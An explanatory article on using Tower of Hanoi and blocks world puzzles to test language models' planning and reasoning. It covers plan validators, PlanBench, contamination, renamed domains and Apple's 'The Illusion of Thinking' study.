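# Puzzle benchmarks for testing the reasoning of language models: Tower of Hanoi, blocks world and their limits

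## The puzzles and how a solution is checked

Tower of Hanoi and blocks world are two small puzzles that researchers use to test whether language models can reason and plan. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The researcher writes out the rules, a starting position and a goal, and the model answers with a list of moves. A short program then carries out the moves one at a time to check whether they follow the rules and reach the goal, so nobody has to judge the answer. Researchers can make the puzzles harder by adding disks or blocks.

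### Tower of Hanoi

Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and N disks of different sizes. The disks start stacked on the first peg in order of size, with the largest at the bottom. The goal is to move the whole stack to the third peg. A player may move only one disk at a time, may take only the top disk from a peg, and may never put a disk on top of a smaller one.

The standard solution is recursive, meaning that it solves the puzzle by solving smaller versions of it. To move N disks to the third peg, the solver moves the top N − 1 disks to the middle peg, then the largest disk to the third peg, and then the N − 1 disks onto it. Any disk may sit on the largest one, so it never blocks the others, and moving the N − 1 disks is a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with one disk fewer. The same method solves that puzzle, and so on down to a single disk, which takes one move.

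Write T(N) for the number of moves this takes. Then T(1) = 1, and

T(N) = T(N − 1) + 1 + T(N − 1) = 2T(N − 1) + 1.

The values of T(N) for N = 1 to 5 are 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31, each one less than a power of two. This pattern holds for every N, because if T(N − 1) = 2^(N−1) − 1, then T(N) = 2(2^(N−1) − 1) + 1 = 2^N − 1.

No shorter solution exists. The largest disk must leave the first peg at some point, and when it does, no smaller disk can be on that peg or the peg it moves to. All N − 1 smaller disks must therefore be on the remaining peg, and getting them there takes at least T(N − 1) moves. After the largest disk has made its last move, moving the smaller disks back on top of it takes at least another T(N − 1) moves.

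Three disks need 7 moves, eight need 255, ten need 1,023 and twenty need 1,048,575. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, but the method does not get any harder. A person can follow one version of it without thinking about recursion. On every odd-numbered move, the smallest disk moves one peg along a fixed cycle: first, third, second and back to first if the number of disks is odd, or first, second, third and back to first if it is even. Every even-numbered move is the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. Someone using this method could finish twenty disks in about twelve days at one move a second, without any planning. Much of the later argument about the puzzle concerns this mismatch between a method that fits in a few lines and a solution that can take a million moves.

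### Checking an answer move by move

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, asked language models to write each move as [disk, from, to]. Disk 1 is the smallest, and the pegs are numbered 0, 1 and 2 from the left, so [1, 0, 2] moves the smallest disk from the first peg to the third. The table gives the seven-move solution for three disks, with the position after each move. Each inner pair of brackets lists the disks on one peg from the bottom up.

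| Move | Written as | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| start | | [3, 2, 1] [ ] [ ] |
| 1 | [1, 0, 2] | [3, 2] [ ] [1] |
| 2 | [2, 0, 1] | [3] [2] [1] |
| 3 | [1, 2, 1] | [3] [2, 1] [ ] |
| 4 | [3, 0, 2] | [ ] [2, 1] [3] |
| 5 | [1, 1, 0] | [1] [2] [3] |
| 6 | [2, 1, 2] | [1] [ ] [3, 2] |
| 7 | [1, 0, 2] | [ ] [ ] [3, 2, 1] |

(This very solution appears in the study's prompt as the worked example, so at three disks a model could simply copy it.)

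A simulator checks the list of moves. It records which disks are on which peg, and before each move it checks four things: the peg numbers are between 0 and 2, the source peg is not empty, the named disk is on top of that peg, and the disk would not land on a smaller one. If a move passes, the simulator updates its record. At the end of the list, it compares the final position with the goal. The seven moves above pass every check and end with all three disks on peg 2, so the simulator accepts them.

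Suppose a model writes [2, 0, 2] as its second move instead of [2, 0, 1]. Disk 2 is on top of peg 0, so it is free to move, but the smaller disk 1 is already on peg 2. The last check fails, and the simulator rejects the answer at move 2.

The simulator detects other mistakes only at a later move. Suppose the second move is right but the third is [1, 2, 0] instead of [1, 2, 1]. The wrong move puts the smallest disk back on top of the largest. It is legal, so the simulator reports no failure until move 4, when disk 3 has to move but disk 1 is on top of it. This matters because Shojaee and colleagues also measured how far into a solution each model got before its first failure, and the move that ruined the solution may have come before the first illegal one. A list can also break no rule and still fail: if move 7 is missing, the smallest disk ends on the wrong peg.

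Grading is all or nothing, so a single illegal move fails the whole answer. Shojaee and colleagues required a plan to be valid, meaning that it breaks no rule and reaches the goal, but not optimal, meaning that it also uses the fewest possible steps. For example, a model could open with [1, 0, 1] and [1, 1, 2], which move the smallest disk to its destination by way of the middle peg, and then continue from move 2 of the table. The simulator would accept this solution even though it takes eight moves instead of seven.

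### Blocks world

Blocks world has a table, a set of blocks and a hand that can hold one block at a time. The blocks start in some arrangement of stacks, and the goal describes another. Only a block with nothing on top of it can move. It can go onto the table, which normally has room for every block, or onto another block that has nothing on top. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a collection of planning tests for language models, uses a common version with four actions: pick up a block from the table, unstack a block from another, put a block down on the table, and stack a block on another.

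A checking program needs the puzzle's rules in an exact form, and planning researchers write them in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL problem consists of a domain file, which lists the kinds of fact that can be true and the actions that can change them, and a task file, which lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal. A state is the set of facts, such as "block C is on block A" or "the hand is empty", that are true at one moment. Any fact not in the set is false. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a state in which the goal holds. A classical planner is a conventional program that searches for a plan.

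Here is the unstack action in PDDL:

```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?top ?below)
  :precondition (and (handempty) (clear ?top)
                     (on ?top ?below))
  :effect (and (holding ?top) (clear ?below)
               (not (handempty)) (not (clear ?top))
               (not (on ?top ?below))))
```

Words with a question mark are blanks for the names of blocks. The preconditions must be true before the action can happen: the hand is empty, the upper block is clear (nothing is on it), and the upper block is on the lower block. The effects are that the hand holds the upper block, the lower block is clear, and the three facts marked "not" stop being true. The same action, apart from the names of the blanks and the order of the facts, appears in *4 Op-blocks world*, a domain file for classical planners, and in the prompts that *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023)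 gave to language models.

Even a problem with three blocks can take some thought. In the Sussman anomaly, block C sits on block A, block B is by itself on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The problem is named after Gerald Sussman, who described it in the early 1970s, when many planning programs split a goal into parts and achieved them one after another.

C starts on top of A, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. A solver that completes one half of this goal before starting the other has to undo its work. If it starts with A on B, it moves C to the table and stacks A on B, but then has to take A off again to put B on C. If it starts by putting B on C, A is under both blocks, and the solver has to take B off C again to free it.

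The way out is to begin on one half, leave it, finish the other, and come back:

1. unstack C from A
2. put down C
3. pick up B
4. stack B on C
5. pick up A
6. stack A on B

At the start, C is on A, A and B are on the table, B and C are clear, and the hand is empty. All three preconditions of the first action therefore hold. Once C is in the hand, A becomes clear, and "C is on A", "C is clear" and "the hand is empty" are removed from the set of true facts. A checker can apply the remaining actions in the same way, and after the sixth, both "A is on B" and "B is on C" are in the set. Six actions is the minimum because each of the three blocks has to move at least once, and every move takes two actions, one to lift the block and one to set it down.

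A plan can be valid but longer than necessary. *Blocks World*, a page at Cardiff University, lists a valid ten-step plan that stacks A on B too early, takes it off again, and then builds the tower properly. The page then removes the four steps that undo one another, which leaves the optimal six-step plan above.

Step counts also depend on how a move is defined. Shojaee and colleagues used a version of blocks world without a hand, in which lifting a block and setting it down is one move, so the Sussman anomaly takes three moves. Their version also allowed only three stacks in place of an open table, so a player could not spread all the blocks out. Scores "at ten blocks" or "at twenty steps" may therefore describe different tasks in different studies.

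### VAL and the difference between valid and optimal

The simulators in the Apple study each handle one puzzle. A PDDL validator does the same job for any problem written in PDDL, because it reads the rules from the domain file. *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) describes the best-known validator. It was first built for the third International Planning Competition, a contest between classical planners, where it checked several thousand plans. PDDL had been the field's shared notation since 1998.

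For puzzles like these, the procedure comes down to a few lines. Call the starting state s₀. For each action a in the plan, check that the preconditions of a hold in the current state s, then compute the next state as

s′ = (s − the facts a deletes) ∪ (the facts a adds).

A plan is valid if every action passes and the goal holds in the final state. In its simplest mode, VAL reports only that a plan has failed. With other settings, it reports which action failed and which facts would have to change to make that action possible, for example that block A must be clear.

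Validators can have bugs too. In *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) found that VAL accepted some faulty plans and crashed on some correct ones. They wrote a replacement and proved that it matches their formal definition of a valid plan, using a program that checks mathematical proofs. Blocks world needs only the simplest features of PDDL, so such bugs seem less of a concern there than in more complex problems.

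Language models often answer in ordinary English, which makes their plans harder to check than those of classical planners. Valmeekam and colleagues ask for one action per line and translate each line back into PDDL before running the validator. If their program cannot extract a plan from the answer, they count the answer as wrong.

A validator accepts plans with unnecessary steps, as an example from Valmeekam and colleagues shows. The red block starts on the blue one and the yellow block on the orange one, and the goal is to have orange on red. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, took yellow off orange and put it down, took red off blue and put it down, then picked up orange and stacked it on red. It didn't need to move red, so four actions would have been enough instead of six, but the benchmark counts the plan as a success. Valmeekam and colleagues test for optimal plans separately, by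 giving each action a cost and asking the model for a plan with the lowest total cost.

In blocks world, finding a valid plan is much easier than finding the shortest one. If the table has room for every block, a planner can always put all the blocks on the table, then build the goal stacks from the bottom up. This moves each block at most twice, and each move takes two actions, so the plan never needs more than four actions per block. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, as Gupta and Nau (1992) proved in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, accept any valid plan, and they noticed that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro often solves blocks world with this table-first method. In Tower of Hanoi, the recursive method already gives the shortest solution, so a model that knows the method doesn't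 have to search for a shorter one.

### Where the puzzles came from

The French mathematician Édouard Lucas released Tower of Hanoi in 1883 under the name "N. Claus (de Siam)", an anagram of "Lucas d'Amiens". The instructions included a legend that priests in Benares are moving 64 golden disks by the same rules, and that the world will end when they finish. At one move a second, that would take about 585 billion years. Programming teachers later adopted the puzzle as a standard example of recursion, and psychologists used it to study how people solve problems. Some psychologists changed the puzzle's physical form but kept its underlying rules, and found that the change affected how well people did. Researchers test something similar in language models when they rename the blocks and actions in a puzzle.

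Blocks world came out of the same early artificial intelligence research as the first planning programs. The anthology *Readings in Planning* (1990) traces that research from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's GPS, which they presented as a simulation of human thought, through Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson's STRIPS (1971), to Sussman's work. The preconditions and effects in PDDL descend from STRIPS.

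Slaney and Thiébaux write on their research web page, *Blocks World*, that blocks world has "little direct practical significance" but has been by far the most frequent example in the planning literature since the 1960s because it is clear and simple. *Benchmark Problems*, a survey of the test problems that planning researchers use, adds that everyone knows it, that its goals can interfere with one another (as in the Sussman anomaly), and that researchers can always build a taller tower.

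Despite this use of blocks world, researchers rarely studied the puzzle itself closely until the 1990s. Slaney and Thiébaux's *Blocks World Revisited* (2001), the main account of their work, supplied methods for generating random problems, fast special-purpose algorithms to compare general planners against, and an analysis of which problems are hard. Without such groundwork, it is difficult to interpret a classical planner's or a language model's score on a set of blocks problems.

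### Reasoning models, tokens and contamination

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually with some randomness in the choice, so the same prompt can lead to a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. For this reason, Shojaee and colleagues took 25 samples from each model at each problem size. An accuracy of 80 per cent means that about four in five attempts succeeded.

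A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. In the trace, the model may try an approach, identify a mistake and start again. Developers commonly train models to do this through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when its final answer is correct. OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without a reasoning trace, which allowed Shojaee and colleagues to compare the same model in both modes.

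A model can produce only a limited number of tokens in one reply. In the Apple study, the limit was 64,000 tokens for the Claude and DeepSeek models, shared between the trace and the answer. The full solution for twenty disks has more than a million moves, so it could not fit even at one token per move, and the [disk, from, to] format needs far more than that. The solution for eight disks has 255 moves and fits easily. For sizes in between, whether the solution fits depends on how many tokens the model uses for each move and how much it writes beforehand.

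Contamination is the presence of test problems, or their solutions, in the text a model learned from. A model that has seen the answer can repeat it, and its score then overstates what it can work out. Shojaee and colleagues turned to puzzles partly because they suspected contamination in mathematics tests. The models they tried did worse on the 2025 edition of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, although human contestants did better in 2025. One possible explanation is that the 2024 problems were in the training data.

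Researchers can generate new puzzle problems, and Corrêa and colleagues made 45 for each type of puzzle they tested. This stops a model from relying on memorised answers, but it can still use a memorised method. The recursive solution to Tower of Hanoi appears in many textbooks and web pages, and a model that has learned it will do well with any number of disks, provided it doesn't stop early or run out of tokens. Renaming is the usual remedy. Valmeekam and colleagues keep the rules of blocks world but replace the names of objects and actions with misleading words or random strings, so that the text never mentions blocks or stacking. The change doesn't affect a classical planner, which uses only the structure of the rules. But when Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning traces on problems with random names, they found that it regularly recognised blocks world anyway.

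## The case for testing with puzzles

When researchers who study planning began testing language models in 2022, most claims that the models could plan rested on everyday tasks, such as arranging a wedding or moving things around a kitchen. Nobody had written down exactly what each step of a wedding requires or changes. Readers therefore had no sure way to show that a plan would fail, and they tended to assume that a plausible one would work.

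*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* divides planning into two tasks: knowing which actions exist and what they do, and ordering them so that no step blocks or undoes another. A model trained on thousands of wedding plans will have learned the actions well, and a wedding plan often needs little careful ordering. In the Sussman anomaly, the actions are trivial, so the difficulty lies entirely in ordering them. The people who build puzzle tests want to measure this ordering ability under controlled conditions, and they argue that several properties of puzzles make this possible.

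### Marking without a human or a second model

A validator always returns the same verdict on the same plan. Human markers are slow and can be lenient, and the usual substitute, a second language model acting as judge, is inconsistent. In an experiment in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), GPT-5-mini judged the same set of GPT-5.4's plans three times. The success rate varied between runs by up to 12 per cent on a meeting-scheduling task and by 6.8 per cent on average across seven tasks. GPT-5-mini is weaker than GPT-5.4, so a stronger judge might be more consistent. But researchers often want to test the strongest models, and a judge that can't solve a problem may also fail to recognise a correct solution.

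A validator avoids this difficulty because checking a plan is much easier than finding one. It only has to carry out each action in turn, whereas the number of possible plans can grow exponentially with their length. Researchers can therefore mark answers to problems they cannot solve themselves. This does not work when the plan must be optimal, because the checker then has to rule out every better plan. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) point out that this is in general as hard as planning itself in *Make Planning Research Rigorous Again!*, a set of guidelines for testing language models on planning.

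A validator also needs no answer key, which can contain mistakes. *End-to-end PDDL Planning* reports faulty reference answers in Natural Plan, a Google benchmark of scheduling and travel problems. Models that did well at scheduling did badly at planning trips, which prompted a manual check that revealed the faults. A blocks world validator instead accepts any plan that follows the rules and reaches the goal, though the rules can also contain mistakes.

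### Locating the mistake

A simulator can find the first illegal move in any list of moves, including one that a model tries and then abandons, whereas a wrong final answer to a mathematics question doesn't show where the working went wrong. Shojaee and colleagues extracted attempted solutions from the reasoning traces of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and recorded where each one appeared, whether it was correct and, if not, at which move it failed. On easy puzzles, the model often found the correct solution early and then went on exploring wrong solutions, which a final score wouldn't show.

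Researchers can also loosen the rules and mark the same plans again to find out what kind of mistake a model makes. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* does this with plans by GPT-4. One version ignores preconditions, so any action is possible at any time. Another ignores deletions, so a fact, once true, stays true. When both are ignored, a plan fails only if some part of the goal was false at the start and no action in the plan ever makes it true. About 39 per cent of GPT-4's blocks world plans still failed. These plans left out an action that the goal required, so their mistakes went beyond picking up a covered block or putting two steps in the wrong order.

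The location of an error is useful as feedback too. Some early studies had a person point out a model's mistakes and ask it to try again, which made it hard to tell whether the model or the person was doing the planning. VAL can report the failed action and the unmet precondition without adding a person's hints. In the same study, GPT-4 received this feedback on 50 blocks world problems it had got wrong and solved 41 of them within 15 rounds.

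*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) also uses exact rules to test four models, each in several agent designs, on problems that need 2 to 30 actions. Most attempts failed, most often because the model tried an action whose preconditions were not met. This suggests adding a validator that blocks impossible actions, a remedy that could not have been identified from the success rate alone.

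### New problems under the same rules

A short program can generate blocks world problems by choosing a random start and a random goal. The validator needs no answer key, so nobody has to solve the problems first. Katz and colleagues count more than 60 puzzles and other planning domains that already have such generators.

The supply of distinct problems depends on the size of the puzzle, however. In blocks world, five blocks can stand in 501 different arrangements, which gives about 250,000 pairs of starting and goal arrangements. Only about 2,100 of these pairs differ by more than the names of the blocks. With ten blocks, the number of distinct problems is close to a billion. Katz and colleagues warn that generators can produce duplicates that differ only in block names, so a random split into training and test problems may put the same problem in both.

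The standard Tower of Hanoi has only one problem for each number of disks. Letting the disks start and finish on any pegs gives more problems, since N disks have 3^N legal positions, but Shojaee and colleagues used the standard form. With that form, the only protection against memorised answers is to use more disks than people usually write out solutions for.

Both puzzles let a researcher change the difficulty while keeping the rules fixed. If a model solves problems with five blocks but fails at twenty, the failure must have something to do with size, because the rules and the kind of question are the same. Testing at several sizes produces a curve instead of a single score, and researchers can extend the curve when models improve. The original PlanBench problems have three to five blocks. After OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8 per cent of them, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) added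 110 harder ones, and Corrêa and colleagues later used up to 477 blocks. By contrast, every problem in the "Game of 24", another popular test, asks the player to make 24 from four numbers, so researchers can't make it harder by increasing its size.

More blocks don't guarantee a harder problem. Katz and colleagues describe a test with up to 20 blocks in which no plan may exceed ten actions. Moving a block takes two actions, so a plan can move at most five blocks, and the rest stay in place.

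### What the AIME scores could not settle

Shojaee and colleagues began to suspect contamination when they compared the mathematics scores of paired models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning trace. They wanted to find out what the trace adds when both models get the same total number of tokens. A model without a trace uses fewer tokens on each attempt, so it gets more attempts. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right.

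On MATH-500, an older set of 500 problems, the two kinds of model did about equally well. The reasoning models were ahead on the 2024 AIME and further ahead on the 2025 AIME. One explanation is that the newer problems are harder and need longer working. The other is contamination. A model without a trace could have recalled answers to the older problems that it could not have worked out, which would hide the benefit of the trace.

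The human contestants' better results in 2025 count against the first explanation, and the dates fit the second. DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025 and contestants sat the first 2025 paper in February, so that model cannot have trained on it. The evidence is weak, though, because there are only 30 AIME questions a year, the contestants change, and a question that teenagers find easy may not be easy for a model. More seriously, the two sets of questions differ both in difficulty and in how long they have been public, and nobody can now write a 2024 question that is equally hard but unseen. In blocks world, by contrast, a researcher can generate new problems of the same size, or add blocks to problems that are all equally new.

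The AIME is one case of a wider pattern. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) cites several studies in which language models did better on problems released before the end of their training data than on later ones. Outsiders can rarely check for contamination directly, because developers often keep the training data secret. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) concludes that the older and more widely copied a benchmark is, the less useful its overall score is for judging a model's quality. If the puzzle problems are new, a model cannot have memorised their answers, though it may have memorised methods for solving them.

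### Rules in the prompt and planners as a baseline

A model that gives a wrong answer to a medical question may have reasoned badly, or it may not have known a fact about a drug. A blocks world prompt contains every rule, the starting position and the goal, so missing knowledge can't be the reason for a failure. Researchers can also add restrictions that a model is unlikely to have seen, such as a table with room for only three stacks, so that a model that merely repeats familiar solutions will break the rules.

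Because the rules are complete, a classical planner can attempt the same problems as a language model from the same information. Its results can show that the problems are solvable and give a sense of how hard they are. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), the planner Fast Downward solved all 600 PlanBench blocks problems in about a quarter of a second each, so they were not especially hard for a machine. One of OpenAI's o1 models solved fewer than half of the problems in a renamed version, taking 82 seconds on average.

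A low score on harder problems can look better when compared with the scores of conventional planning software. The three planners that Corrêa and colleagues used each had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem, and they solved between 26 and 29 of the 45 blocks world problems. A language model that solves two thirds of those problems does about as well as the best of the three.

Human results also help, because they show how well people do on the same kind of problem. Valmeekam and colleagues gave 50 people one PlanBench blocks problem each, with the same instructions that the models received. The problems had only three to five blocks, and 39 people (78 per cent) produced a valid plan.

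### The design of PlanBench

PlanBench combines most of these properties in one benchmark. Valmeekam and colleagues released the first version in 2022 and an expanded one in 2023. To add a puzzle, a researcher supplies a PDDL domain file, a program that generates random problems, and a translator that converts between PDDL and English using a sentence template for each fact and action. The other components work for any puzzle, including VAL and Fast Downward, the planner used to produce the test material.

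The benchmark began with two domains from the International Planning Competition. Blocks world has 600 main problems. Logistics, in which trucks carry packages within cities and planes carry them between cities, has 285. Across all task types and renamed versions, the benchmark has about 26,250 prompts.

Producing a plan is only one of eight task types:

| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
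| Plan generation | Write a valid plan |
| Cost-optimal planning | Write a valid plan with the lowest total cost |
| Plan verification | Decide whether a plan works and, if not, identify what goes wrong |
| Reasoning about execution | State which facts are true after a list of actions |
| Goal reformulation | Solve the example problem again with its goal reordered, shortened or filled out |
| Plan reuse | Solve a new problem with the first part of a plan in the prompt |
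| Replanning | Write a new plan after an unexpected change |
| Plan generalisation | Continue the pattern in some example plans on a new problem |

Only the first two are planning problems in the full sense. The others test abilities that a planner might be expected to have, and they help to explain failures. For example, a solver that finds plans by tracking the blocks should be good at saying where the blocks end up after a list of actions. GPT-4 gave the right final state for 191 of 600 problems, slightly fewer than the 206 for which it wrote a valid plan. The comparison isn't exact, because listing every fact about the final state leaves more room for mistakes than writing a plan, but it gives some reason to doubt that GPT-4 was finding its plans by tracking the blocks.

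The program also generates these other tasks automatically. For replanning in blocks world, it carries out a random part of a plan until the hand is holding a block, then puts that block on top of another. The prompt describes this unexpected change, and the model has to plan from the new position. VAL can check the answer as usual, because the changed position is just another starting state.

A Stanford database holds 11,076 test items from Valmeekam and colleagues' benchmark, with the complete prompts, recorded outputs and original verdicts, so others can re-examine the results problem by problem.

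### Why researchers rename the blocks

A model given a complete set of rules can still use what it learned in training. Words such as "block", "stack" and "table" appear in a great deal of text about how objects behave, and a model might produce a good plan from those associations while making little use of the rules. Drew McDermott had a related concern about classical planners in 1998. He introduced renamed domains into the International Planning Competition to check that the programs could handle any domain from its rules alone.

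Valmeekam and colleagues adopted the idea in a misleading version of blocks world, where "pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", and an empty hand becomes "harmony". The rule that the hand must be empty before it picks up a block becomes a rule that there must be harmony before an attack. These changes would not affect a solver that works only from the rules. GPT-4's score fell almost to zero, both with these names and with random strings, so Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that its successes on ordinary blocks world probably came from pattern matching rather than reasoning.

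That conclusion is open to question. Katz and colleagues, who also want rigorous tests, think that uninformative or misleading names may confuse a language model, and that renamed domains may therefore be a poor way to evaluate one. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) reports that a model given the renamed rules tended to ignore them and answer with the actions of ordinary blocks world. This could support either side, since the model was relying on familiar material, as Valmeekam and colleagues suspected, but was also no longer attempting the problem it had been given. Results on a renamed puzzle are easiest to interpret when the score hardly changes, because the names then cannot have mattered much. If the score falls a lot, the names did matter, but the reason is unclear.

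A published renaming can itself end up in the training data, so *Planning in Strawberry Fields* includes a fresh set of random names. o1-preview scored 37.3 per cent with these names, against 52.8 per cent with the published misleading ones. The prompt format also changed, so the difference does not measure contamination alone. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) still uses renaming, comparing ordinary and renamed blocks world to separate the structure of a problem from the meaning of its words.

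### Guidelines for testing models on planning

Katz and colleagues posted the first version of their guidelines in May 2025, and the International Conference on Machine Learning published the full paper in 2026. They wrote it because they saw studies of language models repeating mistakes that planning researchers had made and corrected decades earlier. Their main advice is as follows:

- Define the states, actions and goals, and say what counts as a solution. A result on finding any valid plan says little about finding the shortest.
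- Check every plan with a separate validator. If the checking code is part of the solver, it may fail to notice that the solver has used an action that does not exist.
- Compare the model with strong programs built for the same problem. For Sudoku, where the order of the steps doesn't matter, that means a constraint solver and not a planner.
- Generate new problems across several domains, and make them harder by increasing the length of the plan or the number of objects.
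- Report the whole cost, including time, memory, calls to the model and retries. This item is on the checklist in Katz and colleagues' one-page summary.

They also answer the objection that real planning tasks are too vague for such rules. They reply that researchers should first find a well-defined version of the task, since otherwise nobody can say whether a plan is correct. Another objection is that guarantees are unnecessary if a model can keep guessing until a validator accepts a plan. That works when valid plans are common among the guesses, but they can become extremely rare as problems get longer. If one guess in a million is valid, finding a valid plan takes a million attempts on average.

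The third objection, and the most relevant to puzzles, is that if contamination is unavoidable, researchers could give up on clean test sets and use harder, more realistic tasks. Katz and colleagues agree that tests have to withstand memorisation. But they argue that realistic tasks often depend on subjective marking, and that they combine reading, searching, tool use and planning in one score, so researchers can't tell from a failure which ability was missing.

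Corrêa and colleagues followed the guidelines when they compared language models with classical planners. They generated new problems in eight domains, gave each model one attempt at each problem, and checked every plan with VAL. Their baselines included two winners of the 2023 International Planning Competition. They also ran renamed versions, although Katz and colleagues have doubts about these.

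### A controlled measurement

Blocks world doesn't have to resemble practical work to be a useful test. Slaney and Thiébaux made this point about classical planners long before anyone tested a language model. On their *Blocks World* page, they defend artificial puzzles as a basis for mathematical theorems and systematic experiments, and as a source of "clear, crisp problems". In *Blocks World Revisited*, they blame the bad reputation of toy problems largely on researchers who understood them superficially and ran poor experiments.

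The claim is therefore limited. If a model solves blocks problems up to a certain size and fails on larger ones, researchers can say what it was asked to do, whether it succeeded, where it first went wrong, and how a planner did on the same problems. They need separate evidence to say whether the result carries over to other work. Valmeekam and colleagues state that a good PlanBench score does not guarantee correct or safe plans in actual use. Shojaee and colleagues call their puzzles a "narrow slice" of reasoning tasks and add that in less structured fields it may be impossible to check every step the way a simulator does for puzzles.

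## The case that puzzle failures show a limit on reasoning

Some researchers argue that if a model has all the rules of a simple, well-known puzzle and still fails, it must lack a general ability to reason step by step. Their main evidence is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025 and revised that November.

Shojaee and colleagues write that they used puzzles mainly to study how models behave as problems get harder, rather than to propose a new benchmark. The models they tested date from early 2025 and newer ones have far surpassed them, so the scores no longer show what the best models can do. The study still matters because much of the later argument about reasoning models starts from it.

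### Four puzzles and matched pairs of models

Besides Tower of Hanoi and blocks world, the study used Checker Jumping and River Crossing. Checker Jumping starts with N red checkers at the left end of a row, N blue ones at the right, and one empty space between them. The goal is to swap the two colours. Red checkers move only right and blue ones only left. An adjacent checker can slide into the empty space, or a checker can jump into it over one checker of the other colour. With one checker of each colour, the swap takes three moves: red slides, blue jumps over it, and red slides again.

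In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents must cross a river in a boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent, on either bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat holds two people when there are two or three pairs and three people when there are more. Somebody has to row it back after each crossing until no one is left to fetch.

The blocks world problems all followed one pattern. The blocks started in two stacks in alphabetical order, with a third space empty, and the goal was a single stack that alternated between blocks from the two. With four blocks, the stacks A-B and C-D (listed from the bottom up) had to become D-B-C-A. Like the other three puzzles, blocks world therefore had essentially one problem at each size, and the 25 samples were repeated attempts at it.

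Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its trace, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same underlying network but writes no trace. They chose the Claude and DeepSeek models because their traces are readable, whereas OpenAI hides the traces of its models. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini at two settings and a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, but only for final scores.

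No model could write and run a program to solve the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues defend this restriction by comparing it to a mathematics exam in which students have to integrate by hand. The teacher already knows the answers and wants to find out whether the students understand the method.

### Where the models failed

The AIME scores had left it unclear how much reasoning traces help. On the puzzles, the benefit depended on problem size. On small problems, the models without a trace matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized problems, the reasoning models were ahead, even when both kinds of model were allowed the same total number of tokens. On large problems, all the models scored zero, though the reasoning models reached zero at larger sizes than the others.

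| Puzzle | What N counts | Fewest moves | Size at which accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | disks | 2^N − 1 | about 8 (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | checkers of each colour | (N + 1)² − 1 | about 4 (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | actor–agent pairs | grows roughly in line with N | about 3 (11 moves) |
| Blocks world | blocks | grows roughly in line with N | about 30 |

The exact point of failure varied between models. On Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, but DeepSeek-R1 still solved 18.2 per cent of its attempts at eight disks and collapsed only at nine.

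The number of moves does not explain the differences between puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its trace, was almost perfect on five disks, which take 31 moves. It could not solve River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11, and its first error typically came at about the fourth move. (The November revision covers only problems with fewer than six pairs, because larger groups need a bigger boat.)

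Shojaee and colleagues answer the possible objection that River Crossing offers more choices at each step by arguing that the problem is still tiny at this size. Six people and a boat can be split between the two banks in at most 2^7 = 128 ways, many of them against the rules, while eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi have 6,561 legal positions. But this comparison matters only for a solver that searches, and a solver that knows the Tower of Hanoi method doesn't need to. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that familiarity made the difference, because River Crossing problems with more than two pairs are probably rare on the web and the models may have seen few of them in training.

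Performance within Tower of Hanoi was uneven too. With ten disks, the first error usually came around move 100 of 1,023, but with twelve it sometimes came before move 50. The shortest solution for twelve disks begins with the entire solution for ten, because moving twelve disks to the third peg requires first moving eleven to the middle peg, which in turn requires first moving ten to the third peg. A solver that applied the method consistently would therefore do equally well on the first 1,023 moves of both puzzles. Some of the gap may be chance, since a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next.

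### Shorter traces and a supplied algorithm

Shojaee and colleagues also counted the tokens in each reasoning trace as a measure of "reasoning effort". The traces became longer as the puzzles grew, then became shorter close to the size at which accuracy collapsed, although the models were well below their token limits. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues had expected harder problems to produce longer traces, and they took the drop as a sign that there is a limit to how far these models can extend their reasoning.

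In another experiment, the researchers put the solution method in the prompt. For Tower of Hanoi, this was the recursive procedure, written as pseudocode (an informal outline of a computer program). They expected the models to do better because following a known method should take much less work than discovering one. The models' scores did not improve and still collapsed at about the same puzzle size.

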